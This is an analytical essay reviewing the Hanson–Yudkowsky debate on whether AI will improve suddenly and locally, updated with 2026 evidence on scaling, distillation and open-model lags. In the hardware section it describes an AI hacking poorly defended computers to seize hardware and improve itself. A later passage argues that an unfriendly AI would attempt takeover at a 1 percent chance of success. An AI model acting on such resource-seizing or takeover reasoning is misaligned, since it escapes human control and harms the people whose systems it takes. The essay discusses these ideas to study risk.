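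Google DeepMind's steady line and Anthropic's steeper one come from different internal indices, so the difference may partly reflect how each company measures progress. If the difference is real, AI can write most of a leading laboratory's code without changing its rate of progress. Anthropic would then gain about a year of progress on such a rival every year, as long as the rival could not copy whatever made Anthropic faster.

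## Sudden leaps without self-improvement

An AI could also become much more capable very quickly without improving itself, if its designers made one very good discovery or gave it far more hardware. Yudkowsky argued this in "Hard Takeoff", posted on 2 December 2008. He called recursive self-improvement the biggest and sharpest break with the past, but "nowhere near being the only such factor". He also described a threshold in general intelligence, a sudden gain in computing power, fast hardware that nobody yet knew how to use for thinking, and insight into AI theory. If one of these is enough for a leap, weak feedback from self-improvement doesn't rule out a foom.

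Hanson's answer was about lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in a few large steps rather than many small ones. He thought a capable mind depends on a vast number of details, so no single discovery could put one project far ahead of the rest.

### The last gear

Humans and chimpanzees share 95 percent of their DNA, by Yudkowsky's figure, and have broadly similar brain anatomy, but their abilities are very different. Yudkowsky took this as weak evidence that general intelligence has a threshold, where adding the last component makes a mind far more powerful. If so, an AI's programmers might turn a mediocre design into an astonishing one with a few final changes.

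Yudkowsky conceded that the two lineages separated long enough ago for many complex adaptations to build up, so the gap could be the sum of a long series of changes. He also conceded that evolution could not have built an otherwise finished system that lacked one part, so anyone who believes in a final set of changes has to explain what they were. He suggested that the brain might have begun to model or control itself, or that motivation might have changed, for example through more curiosity. If the change was in motivation, he would not expect the same jump in an AI, though he would expect the AI to be effective at an earlier stage than the evolutionary record suggests. He allowed too that none of this might apply to minds that programmers build.

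Our ancestors took millions of years to cross the gap, so it supports speed only in the sense that the result was very large for the size of the change in design, and a programmer can change a design in an afternoon. The gap supports locality even less, because a laboratory a few months behind the leader might reach the same threshold a few months later. Yudkowsky later recalled that Hanson saw the gap as a one-time gain that came when humans became able to accumulate knowledge through culture. If so, the gap is no reason to expect another leap of the same kind above the human level.

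### More hardware overnight

Yudkowsky next imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that its current plans would take fifty years. It studies the machine code of operating systems and routers, finds flaws, and takes over poorly defended computers across the Internet. It might also get its hardware legally, by selling a service in such demand that the income from half of its rented computers covers the rent on all of them.

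He guessed that ten thousand times as much computing power might make such an AI improve only ten times as fast. That would cut the fifty years to five, which is still slow. But each later improvement to the program would run on all the new hardware, and so would do more to produce the next one. Yudkowsky compared this to a pile of uranium, where adding more can start a chain reaction even though the neutrons follow the same rules in a pile of any size. The windfall involves no self-improvement, but in this example it leads to a foom only through self-improvement.

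He again cited the growth of the human brain as evidence that extra computing power helps, though he warned that such analogies are "always fraught". A human might have hardly more raw computing power than a chimpanzee but waste less of it. He also granted that a stupid algorithm would gain very little from more hardware.

He expected one large mind to gain more than a crowd would. He wrote that four chimpanzees don't add up to one human, and that a thousand scientists who talk to one another can't match one who has read all their papers and can connect the contents directly. This is plausible, but nobody had compared a crowd of people with a single mind many times the size of a human one. He made the same point when criticising those who favour crowds.

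Seizing computers best supports both speed and locality, because the AI gains computing power that everyone else loses. It also fits Hanson's own list of what widens a gap between competitors, which includes resources worth much more than it takes to seize and defend them. Renting computers also gives the AI speed, but it supports locality less because rivals can rent them too.

### Fast chips and slow neurons

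An overhang is a set of unused resources that a system can suddenly put to use. Yudkowsky suspected that ordinary computer chips contained one. A processor in 2008 ran at about two billion cycles per second, while a neuron fires about a hundred times per second at best. Neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that any real-time mental process must finish in fewer than a hundred sequential steps. The brain compensates by doing many things at once, but Yudkowsky suspected that most of this parallel activity just retrieved stored answers. If so, a medium-sized cluster with the right program might think much faster than a person, even with less total computing power than a brain. Whoever found that program would cause a sudden jump in the speed of thought.

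He offered this as a suspicion. In a comment that month, he guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps one from 1996, but added that he had "no real numbers behind it". A commenter on "Hard Takeoff" objected that the brain's low speed is no sign of waste, because its billions of small processors do real work in parallel.

This kind of overhang would make a system fast without giving its owner much of a lead. Every laboratory already has fast chips, so the only thing a leader could keep from its rivals is the program.

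Since then, developers have advanced by using far more hardware. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations each. Anthropic regards this as less than outsiders had assumed, but a desktop computer doing a hundred billion operations per second would need about thirty million years to perform 10^26. This counts against the idea that a new program would find enough hardware already available. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's guess, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, and much better designs may exist.

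### An AI that can do AI theory

Evolution searches among small changes to existing genes, whereas a designer who understands a problem can go straight to a distant solution. Yudkowsky expected a jump, "the real FOOM", when an AI understood AI theory as human researchers do. Besides having access to its own source code, the AI would have to be able to rewrite the standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. He thought this ability would appear at around the same time as human-level ability in general, but called his own sense of this untrustworthy.

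The argument supports speed through feedback, because the AI uses its insight to improve itself. It supports locality only if no other project has a system with similar insight. A commenter pointed out that if foom requires an AI that can rewrite a textbook, there might be years or decades of warning. This objection has held up fairly well. The AI systems that METR studied at Anthropic in 2026 were already speeding up AI research while people still directed it, so AI systems seem to be gaining this ability bit by bit.

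### Cyc and the case for content

Hanson had argued the day before that knowledge matters more than design. Yudkowsky had praised Eurisko but written that its author, Douglas Lenat, then "started wasting his life on Cyc", a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand. In "I Heart Cyc", Hanson replied that Lenat had turned to Cyc because of what he learned from Eurisko, and that Eurisko's admirers should take that lesson seriously.

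Lenat had concluded that architecture, the general design of a mind, is overrated compared with content, the detailed knowledge it holds. He thought machines learn slowly because they start out knowing so little, so he wanted people to write down knowledge until a system had enough to ask good questions, read, and learn for itself. If he was right, a brilliant new design would be of little use to its owners until they had filled it with knowledge, which would take many people many years. Hanson concluded that this would make "architecture-based fooms less plausible". He admitted that Cyc still held only a small fraction of common sense and that it gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

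Lenat's plan also has a threshold, however. Once a program had learned to read, it would no longer have to wait for people to type in knowledge and could work through a library at machine speed. Hanson doesn't discuss this in his post, although it would be a sudden leap in content.

In the comments, Yudkowsky wrote that Cyc consisted almost entirely of "fake knowledge", because its facts were English words arranged in a structure and only human readers knew what the words meant. He proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a random string and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before. Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but he thought the rest of its knowledge would be bogus. Cyc also lacked probabilistic reasoning, senses and any means of acting, and he wrote that he would not fear it even if it had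 a million programmers and a computer the size of the Moon.

Hanson answered that conversation is a kind of action, and that random strings would ruin anyone's ability to converse. Yudkowsky replied that a chimpanzee has a far more sophisticated mind than Cyc, yet nobody can explain to it that Paris is the capital of France; people can only train it to hold up the right signs in order. Hanson was unimpressed, because computers already did many things that chimpanzees can't learn. He thought researchers should look for whichever weak ability would best lead to stronger ones, and wrote that answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be that ability.

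### A theory of cities

Hanson explained his scepticism about large steps most vividly in "Is the City-ularity Near?", which he wrote on 9 February 2010, although the ebook prints it among the posts of December 2008. He started from estimates that land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002. By his figures that was about 27 percent of the value of all land in developed countries, though he wrote "over 30%". Most of this value comes from how people have organised the city, and nobody understands that organisation deeply.

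Hanson pointed out that nobody worries about a sudden leap in city design. In such a leap, some very clever people would discover a deep mathematical theory of cities and design a far better one. Everyone would move there and pay them trillions, and they would use the money to improve the theory, build a war machine with it and enslave the rest of us. But good cities come mostly from getting a lot of details right, so no city suddenly becomes vastly better than the others. He thought minds were similar, with so many parts depending on one another that nobody ever knows enough to redesign the whole thing at once.

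The comparison to a city is persuasive for a mind that engineers assemble by hand. It is weaker for software in general, because a developer can repeatedly build a program from scratch, test it and discard it, which nobody can do with a city. A more fundamental problem is that a short learning procedure might find the details by itself, producing a mind as intricate as a city even though its designers understood only the procedure. Hanson's premise about details would then be true, but his conclusion that progress would be gradual would not follow.

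### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned in roughly this way. DeepMind's earlier Go programs had first studied the games of human experts, and used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and started with only the rules. It played against itself, searching ahead for better moves than the network suggested, and the network was then trained to favour those moves. After three days it was stronger than any human player. It became the strongest version of AlphaGo up to then, using only four of Google's specialised AI chips.

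Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side, for three reasons. The program became better after its designers discarded all the knowledge of Go that players had built up over centuries. One laboratory built it from simple parts, while Hanson expected AI to need many specialised components from a whole economy of suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

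He acknowledged that AlphaGo Zero was clearly not a general AI, and that Go is a closed system in which a program can create its own practice games. Self-play was a kind of loop, because a stronger player makes a stronger opponent, but the program never changed its learning algorithm.

Hanson replied that the issue was whether one small system could beat the rest of the world combined, across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Computer science had long had simple, general tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and he considered AlphaGo Zero one more. He argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools, and that managing the complexity is usually the hard part. He allowed that a team that found the last tool anyone needed might foom, but he doubted that simple tools would ever be enough.

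Hanson was right that a lead in Go gives little advantage outside Go. DeepMind's success shows that one system can improve very quickly in one field, which is weak evidence about locality in Yudkowsky's sense. But Hanson also wrote that, at past rates of progress, human-level AI might take centuries. That looks much less plausible now, because nine years later public models could do some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day.

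A commenter on Hanson's reply suggested a better test than the Go result. The commenter found Hanson's view more convincing, but said that long-run data could change their mind if AI systems kept becoming more capable without becoming more complex. It might take a decade of programs to show such a trend, since a single program could not.

### What Yudkowsky changed by 2021

In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that Yudkowsky's early writings had relied too heavily on self-improvement as an abstraction. Yudkowsky said the rise of deep learning and AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, had shifted his views a lot. He said he had focused on an interesting way for AI to advance, which was also his strongest argument against Hanson, and had missed a more boring one, in which developers put 10,000 of Google's AI chips to work on a problem and actually make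 progress. He regarded this as a way to get powerful capabilities without self-improvement.

In another discussion that year, he softened his position on speed. He reasoned that if AI can gain a great deal from hardware alone, it might spend some time at interesting levels below superintelligence before any foom begins. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, a hard takeoff doesn't require self-improvement, and Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary work by people may bring large enough leaps first.

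Yudkowsky did not withdraw the older argument. He told Ngo that he had always meant self-improvement as the way an already advanced AI would go much further, not as the way it would reach human-level generality. The 2008 text only partly supports this. At the end of "Hard Takeoff" he wrote that a primitive AI fooming into a sophisticated one was only one of several possible courses, "albeit a major one".

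Yudkowsky also told Ngo that rapid scaling had defeated Hanson's reasons for doubting that AI would advance quickly. That is a fair point against Hanson's picture of slow accumulation, but it does not show that the gains would be local to one project, because any company with enough money can buy ten thousand chips.

### What language models show about design and knowledge

Language models learn mostly by predicting text. Their designers write a fairly compact program, and training then sets billions of numbers that hold nearly everything the model has learned. A commenter on "Hard Takeoff" anticipated this in 2008, writing that an AI's working code would probably be small and already well optimised, and that the mind itself would consist of a vast number of learned values. An AI would therefore gain little by rewriting its code, and its learned values might be too tangled for it to improve.

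These models partly support both men's arguments. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc's hand-written facts would not lead to a general mind, and Hanson was wrong to expect serious AI projects to import them. But models that learned to handle text also acquired an enormous amount of content, and the ability to answer encyclopedia questions led to stronger abilities, as Hanson had thought it might. The text on the web was also a kind of overhang, because it held an immense amount of knowledge that for years nobody knew how to get into a machine without typing it in again.

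Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of better data and better models. They trained small models using combinations of published model recipes and public text datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, then compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models had cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

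This favours content, but Patel and Han warned against reading too much into it. Many changes to model design had mattered because they made it possible to train much larger models, a benefit their test could not measure. Their largest runs used about a ten-millionth of 10^26 operations, and careful selection of text probably matters more for a small model than for a large one. Their test also leaves out the biggest change in design, the Transformer, because their starting point, the 2019 GPT-2 recipe, already used it. Google researchers introduced this type of network in 2017, and nearly all leading language models now use it.

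Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments on this earlier change, which compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The Transformer was 6 times as efficient with about 10^15 operations of training and 28 times as efficient with 10^17. The researchers extrapolated the advantage to 91 times at the scale on which the Transformer's inventors introduced it. The same design idea therefore gave a much larger advantage with more computing power, much as Yudkowsky's argument about hardware would suggest.

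Those experiments also found that most improvements were small. When the results are extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2025, the Transformer and a later change in the balance between model size and training data account for 91 percent of the total efficiency gain. This evidence suggests that progress in efficiency has been quite lumpy. However, the 91 percent figure depends on extrapolating from small experiments across many orders of magnitude, and it measures how well models predict text, not how well they do useful work.

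The difference between prediction and useful work turned out to be large. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, examined pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any further training. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and was responding to a proposal from OpenAI that laboratories use this measure to set limits for themselves. He objected that the loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which training rewards the model for successful attempts at tasks. IT之家 reported his figures for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

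| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was by far the best at predicting text, which is the closest measure here of how much content a model has, but o1 and o3 scored higher. Developers train these two reasoning models to work through a problem before answering. Their advantage doesn't fit neatly under architecture or content, since it came from training in how to use what they had already learned.

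IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish crediting much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms rather than to more computing power alone. This suggests that hardware isn't the whole explanation. But "algorithms" can cover network design, training methods and sometimes the choice of data, so the remark doesn't show whether Hanson or Yudkowsky is right.

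Language models partly meet the commenter's 2017 test. Their basic design has changed little since GPT-2, while their abilities have grown enormously. But the work around that design, such as collecting data and creating tasks for reinforcement learning, has become much more elaborate, and Hanson could reasonably count this work as the detail he had in mind.

Two sets of measurements show that AI progress has recently sped up, but neither shows a leap from mediocre to overwhelming ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and traced it to reasoning models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, which the company had tested on its own code. The logarithm of the models' perplexity, a measure of prediction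 error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The step from GPT-4o to o1 was a gain of 15.5 points, while Anthropic's leading models had been gaining about 14 points a year on the same index. One new way of training therefore equalled a little over a year of ordinary progress, which is a large lump by Hanson's standards and a very small one by Yudkowsky's. Anthropic's models made a similar gain, from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 140 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with almost no change in loss, so at least two rival companies had found gains of this kind.

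## One AI or an economy of AIs: whether improvements spread

A sudden leap gives a project a lasting lead only if its rivals can't soon make the same leap. On 3 December 2008, the day after "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky argued in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" that the improvements an AI makes would mostly stay inside it. Hanson expected AI developers to share improvements and settle on common standards, as the makers of most other technologies have done.

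### The courses Yudkowsky allowed

Yudkowsky thought his theory left room for AI to develop in three ways:

- Programmers with partial insight create a mind that is duller than they are but much faster. Its improvements to itself feed on one another until it is as capable as a very smart human. It then comes to understand intelligence, and the fastest part of the rise begins. Yudkowsky called this the "major nightmare scenario" for the origin of an unfriendly AI.
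- Programmers with partial insight create a mind that does many things well but can't usefully modify itself. They have to push it along, and it may climb fairly smoothly to average human ability. Yudkowsky thought this less likely and said it would count against him to some degree.
- Programmers with deep insight create a mind that can show that a change to itself is safe before making it. Its caution would slow it down, while its insight would speed it up. Yudkowsky saw no other way to make a Friendly AI.

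All three could happen in a world with a dozen competing laboratories, so Yudkowsky needed a separate argument for locality.

### A "collective FOOM"

He built that argument around a scenario he ruled out, which was his best guess at what Hanson considered most likely for AI. In it, a large and varied population of AIs match or exceed humans in their own fields, but none does everything that people do or is more capable overall than a person. They trade knowledge and skills widely. Together with their owners and the surrounding economy, they go through a "collective FOOM" of self-improvement that none could manage alone. Growth remains exponential, but with a much shorter doubling time than now. The benefits reach suppliers and trading partners worldwide, including existing people and companies.

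This scenario has speed, because the whole economy doubles quickly, and feedback, because the AIs' improvements help them make further improvements. But it lacks locality, so a collective foom is a contradiction by the definition Yudkowsky had given two days earlier. He was now using "foom" for shared growth, as Hanson had in "Emulations Go Foom".

Yudkowsky warned that he might be criticising a "straw misrepresentation" of Hanson, and said Hanson had done the same to him. Hanson had suggested in a 1999 essay, which he reposted the week before, that software might be "collectively much smarter than people" long before anyone bothered to build a single module that could pass for human in conversation. But he also wrote that software might get smarter slowly. So the essay supports the part of Yudkowsky's summary about many specialised AIs, but not the part about a foom. Hanson's forecasts of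 very fast growth came from other work, in which he thought emulations were the most likely cause.

### Whether one skill can stand alone

Yudkowsky first objected to the idea of specialised AIs. He compared the brain to an economy with production lines, in which specialised parts pass information to one another and every human ability is a final product. An AI with humanlike skill in only one field, he argued, would be like a world economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He made an exception for programs like Deep Blue, which beat people at chess in an inhuman way. But biological research, for example, draws on long-range planning, new hypotheses and very abstract ideas, and he thought a mind that could do it could learn many other jobs.

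He was largely right. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranks them on nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. When it rebuilt this index in October 2026, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first on three tests and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on two. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came first on another. These are general systems competing across the same wide range of work, not narrow specialists. But they belong to three rival companies, and each leads on at least one test, so useful minds being general doesn't mean there will be only one.

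### Trading thoughts and code

Yudkowsky wrote that if two AIs see an apple for the first time and each builds further thoughts on its own concept of it, those thoughts are "effectively written in a different language", even if both AIs run the same source code. The AIs could start a shared vocabulary by looking at the same apple and noting which concept each has in mind. But they would need a special language to go much further, and communicating would be far harder if their designs differed. He said he could hardly imagine any two of the systems he had heard proposed at conferences on general AI trading what they had learned.

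Yudkowsky found support in how programmers worked in 2008. A programmer could get a database of recorded chess games, but nobody sold ready-made concepts to plug into a new program. It was easier to start with some standard examples and have the program relearn everything, and cheaper computing would make that easier still. Yudkowsky accepted that designers might build a family of AIs specifically to trade with one another. He also doubted that translation problems would hold up superintelligences for long.

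Yudkowsky made a similar argument about code. An AI can change its own code far more easily than it can sell the change to an AI written differently. General insights would spread more easily, although only a few algorithms had come into wide use in the field. But to benefit from one, an AI would have to know what the algorithm was for and how to fit it into its own design. An AI that understood this could do AI theory, which he thought would be enough to set off its own rapid rise. By the time AIs could trade improvements, one of them would probably already have taken off.

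This leaves out the programmers. While people still build AIs, they can read about a rival's algorithm and rewrite it for their own system, even if neither AI understands it. Sharing depends on the AIs themselves only once improvements arrive faster than people can study them.

Yudkowsky also wrote that improvements would stay where they were made if AI projects still had completely different designs, as they did in 2008, and that it was up to Hanson to show that this would change.

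### People in a shared rise

Yudkowsky then argued that people would be in danger even if Hanson was right about trade and most of the improvements in any one AI came from other AIs. Humanity would be like "a country that no one can invest in". The brain is undocumented and did not evolve to be upgraded, so even an emulated person could use few of the AIs' discoveries. Biological brains would not speed up at all.

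Economists might answer with the law of comparative advantage, under which two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Yudkowsky remarked that, by this law, unemployment should not exist. It exists because hiring someone brings burdens such as taxes, training, supervision and the risk of trusting a stranger. He argued that AIs thinking several orders of magnitude faster than people would not spend what felt like a year explaining an idea to a human, only to get a slow and probably wrong answer.

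This argument doesn't depend on locality. In a comment the week before, Yudkowsky had described many unfriendly AI projects that trade with one another, keep pace with one another, reach a compromise and "eat the biosphere" together. So even if Hanson was right that improvements spread, people could still lose everything. But the argument is no reason to expect a single winner.

Hanson replied to a similar worry about emulations in "Wrapping Up", on 7 December. He thought emulations would spare humans mainly because exterminating humans would threaten the institutions that kept peace among the emulations. This reply works only if there are many powerful parties who need such institutions, so for Hanson people's safety did depend on there being no single winner. Its weakness is that powerful groups have often kept the peace among themselves while denying property rights to everyone else.

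### Dreams of self-sufficiency

Hanson had reposted his 1999 essay as "Dreams of Autarky" on 27 November. Autarky means self-sufficiency, and Hanson thought futurists expected far too much of it. Cells make most of what they need, and small tribes once did too, but people now depend on a worldwide division of labour. Yet he thought futurists still imagined space colonies that supplied their own materials and energy, although colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to build and almost nobody wanted those. They also imagined a single device that could manufacture nearly anything.

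Hanson saw the same mistake in the idea that a sudden advance could let one small group take over the world. That would require a field of technology where progress depended only on advances within the field, and where a small group could keep making them. Great progress in that field alone would also have to be enough to dominate everyone else. Hanson accepted that small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but he argued that small groups that traded with the rest of the world were improving too, and remained far ahead.

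In the comments, Yudkowsky agreed that automation would probably increase gradually. Hanson replied that even highly automated producers might depend on one another, with each group automating certain parts of production and sending physical inputs to the rest. Yudkowsky pointed out that an ordinary computer does its own hard calculations rather than sending them to distant specialised processors, although sending information costs almost nothing. Hanson answered that there had been time for both computing and manufacturing to adapt to current conditions, and he doubted that anyone knew which way those conditions would change.

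The example of the computer is now dated. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives the size of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, as about 1.56 terabytes. The developers of vLLM, a program for running models, call for at least eight high-end chips to run it, and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, lists a setup with 64 or more. Hardly anyone has such a machine at home, so most users send their requests to someone else's machine.

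However, dependence on suppliers limits a leader's advantage only if those suppliers also serve its rivals. A company that has to buy its chips abroad can fall behind if a foreign government stops the sale. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that several people in Washington wanted stricter export controls to put the United States further ahead of China.

### Shared standards

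On 6 December, Hanson answered the argument about incompatible minds in "Shared AI Wins". New technologies, he wrote, first appear in many forms and then converge on one that later seems obvious. The abandoned forms he listed included steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes. As standards settle, competitors concentrate on small variations, and those who keep unusual designs usually end up on the margins. He thought the speakers at Yudkowsky's conferences disagreed so much because they were visionaries, and that companies selling software tried much harder to be compatible.

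Hanson added that it was "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical design. Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby was an example of this. Hanson answered that babies inherit a lot of information about which patterns to look for, and that adults then direct their attention and tell them things. He said an AI would likewise have to find a way to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

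Hanson was right about convergence, as the spread of the Transformer shows. He was too dismissive of learning from raw data. But the data that worked was a huge amount of human writing, which is close to the inherited knowledge he had in mind.

### Having a lead and controlling the world

A project can be far ahead without ruling anyone. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether such a lead would turn into rule at the end of November, after Yudkowsky imagined a state with a one-day lead in emulated researchers and Shulman described a cartel of loyal copies.

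Hanson replied on 29 November with "Total Tech Wars". He wrote that any new technology helps some people more than others, so anyone can describe it as a race or a war. If people believe that their opponents want total victory, they stop cooperating and put everything into winning. This belief is self-fulfilling, because "a total war exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". Hanson accepted that a group with the last breakthrough needed for cheap emulations might become enormously rich and could turn its wealth into military power. But he asked why AI was more likely than other large innovations to produce such a war. He also thought governments tended to overestimate the advantage of being first.

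Yudkowsky disliked the phrase and preferred "winner-take-all". In a comment he distinguished three kinds of technology by how far sharing would keep competitors level:

- Progress is smooth enough that nobody can take everything, even if competitors share nothing.
- Progress is steeper, so that a competitor who shares nothing can pull ahead and dominate. If everyone shares, the leader produces only a small part of the progress it uses and can't dominate.
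- Progress has cliffs or is hard to share. A competitor can make one more discovery and gain the option of taking over, even after everyone has tried to share. It may also be able to leave the sharing agreement, watch what others publish and keep its own advances private.

Hanson's warning about self-fulfilling beliefs applies only to the middle case, where the outcome depends on whether people choose to share. Yudkowsky placed molecular manufacturing there, but thought AI fell outside it because of abrupt thresholds. Hanson said an argument for such thresholds might work, but he had not yet seen one.

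The next day, in "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give some local group the option of becoming a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. A group with that option might decline it, or use it without killing or ruling anyone. A singleton can also arise without one group getting far ahead of the others, for example as a world government. Yudkowsky said that if AIs turned out to improve too slowly to take over, he would work for a shared constitution controlled by majority vote, because he thought a future with no central authority would be wasteful and cruel.

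He thought an unfriendly AI with a decisive lead would almost certainly take control. He imagined one that valued trading with others at 10 units and taking over the universe at 1,000, and concluded that it would take over. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, such an AI should try whenever its chance of success is above 1 percent, so it might attack with much less than a decisive lead. But its willingness to attack would not make it more likely to win.

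Hanson answered that an AI that saw itself in a total war would of course fight, but that Yudkowsky had not defined "unfriendly". He added that a plan to build an AI that takes over the world "sure sounds like total war to me", although he might join Yudkowsky's coalition if he accepted the assumptions. James Miller suggested that Hanson was discussing the world after the first emulations and Yudkowsky the world after an intelligence explosion.

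How much a lead is worth has become a practical question. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants democracies to slow AI development, but by no more than their lead over authoritarian states. Qian asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be and got no clear answer. She argues that fear of losing a race makes people overreact to selective evidence of Chinese success. Hanson had given a similar warning about framing technologies as wars.

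A project that is behind can still do great harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, a freely downloadable Chinese model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 for each of six releases. In December, major American technology companies and the US government called for a rapid move to new forms of encryption after recent advances in code-breaking. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz warned that some new AI abilities might have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. Even if a lead of a few months never lets anyone control the world, it is valuable because it can give defenders time to repair a weakness.

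### What spreads between AI projects now

Designs for AI models spread easily. Mixture-of-experts, a design in which a model uses only some of its learned values (called weights or parameters) for each piece of text, is now common among rival developers. GLM-5.2, an earlier version of the model that attacked Firefox, has 744 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion of them for each piece of text, according to Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026). Training methods spread too. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, only four months after OpenAI announced o1, its first.

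Companies now give away entire trained models by publishing their weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run an exact copy. Information about how the models were trained is harder to get. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full information about training data that a strict definition of open source requires. Yudkowsky had expected the reverse, that a few general insights would spread easily and learned content would be the hardest thing to trade.

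Yudkowsky's point about different internal languages still partly holds, because an engineer can't simply take one model's knowledge of chemistry and insert it into another model with a different design. But developers can train one model on another's outputs, which is called distillation. The teacher model writes answers in ordinary language or code and the student learns from them, so the two don't need to store knowledge in the same way. Yudkowsky had thought it would be easier to share data and repeat the learning than to trade thoughts, and distillation does this with data produced by an AI.

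Distillation lets anyone who can buy access to a leader's model gain some of the leader's advantage. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models illicitly, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. The White House suggested sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed an open letter against restricting open models. Developers who object to distillation usually complain that it breaks their terms of service, because it isn't clear that copyright protects a model's weights.

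These accusations don't show how much distillation helped. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, attributes Kimi K3's success to scaling up known methods, including data, algorithms and architecture. A rival can catch up whether it copies an improvement or finds it independently, so evidence that rivals keep up counts against locality even if very little leaks.

Much of this sharing is also voluntary, and companies can stop. RedMonk (2026), a firm of technology analysts, thinks companies keep their models closed partly to create a scarcity they can profit from. Meta used to publish the weights of its Llama models but has kept its newer Muse Spark closed. A company that keeps its best models private can still study what others publish, like the competitor in Yudkowsky's example that leaves the sharing agreement.

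### How long rivals take to catch up

The code-breaking announcements led the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka to measure how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matches each open model with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on a general index of ability. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

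Other measurements give longer lags, especially in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a cybersecurity gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers tests of two Chinese models, reports that the gap had since narrowed. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some public and some private.

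| What was compared | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | about 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks completed | about 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
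| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

Developers can tune their models to benchmark questions they have seen, so it matters whether a benchmark is public or private. IT之家 reported that the leading closed model's advantage over the best open one grew from 3 points to 12 when Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private questions or hidden answers and gave more weight to practical work. The estimated lag of about three months may therefore be too short.

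These figures also don't directly measure the gap between the leader and its closest competitor, which is what locality is about. That competitor may be another closed company that trails by less. But Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the real leader could be further ahead than public models suggest. Still, none of the measurements shows one project pulling far ahead of the rest of the world. At the pace of 2026, Hanson's picture of a moderate lead that others keep closing fits better than Yudkowsky's.

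### Why a short lag can be a large gap

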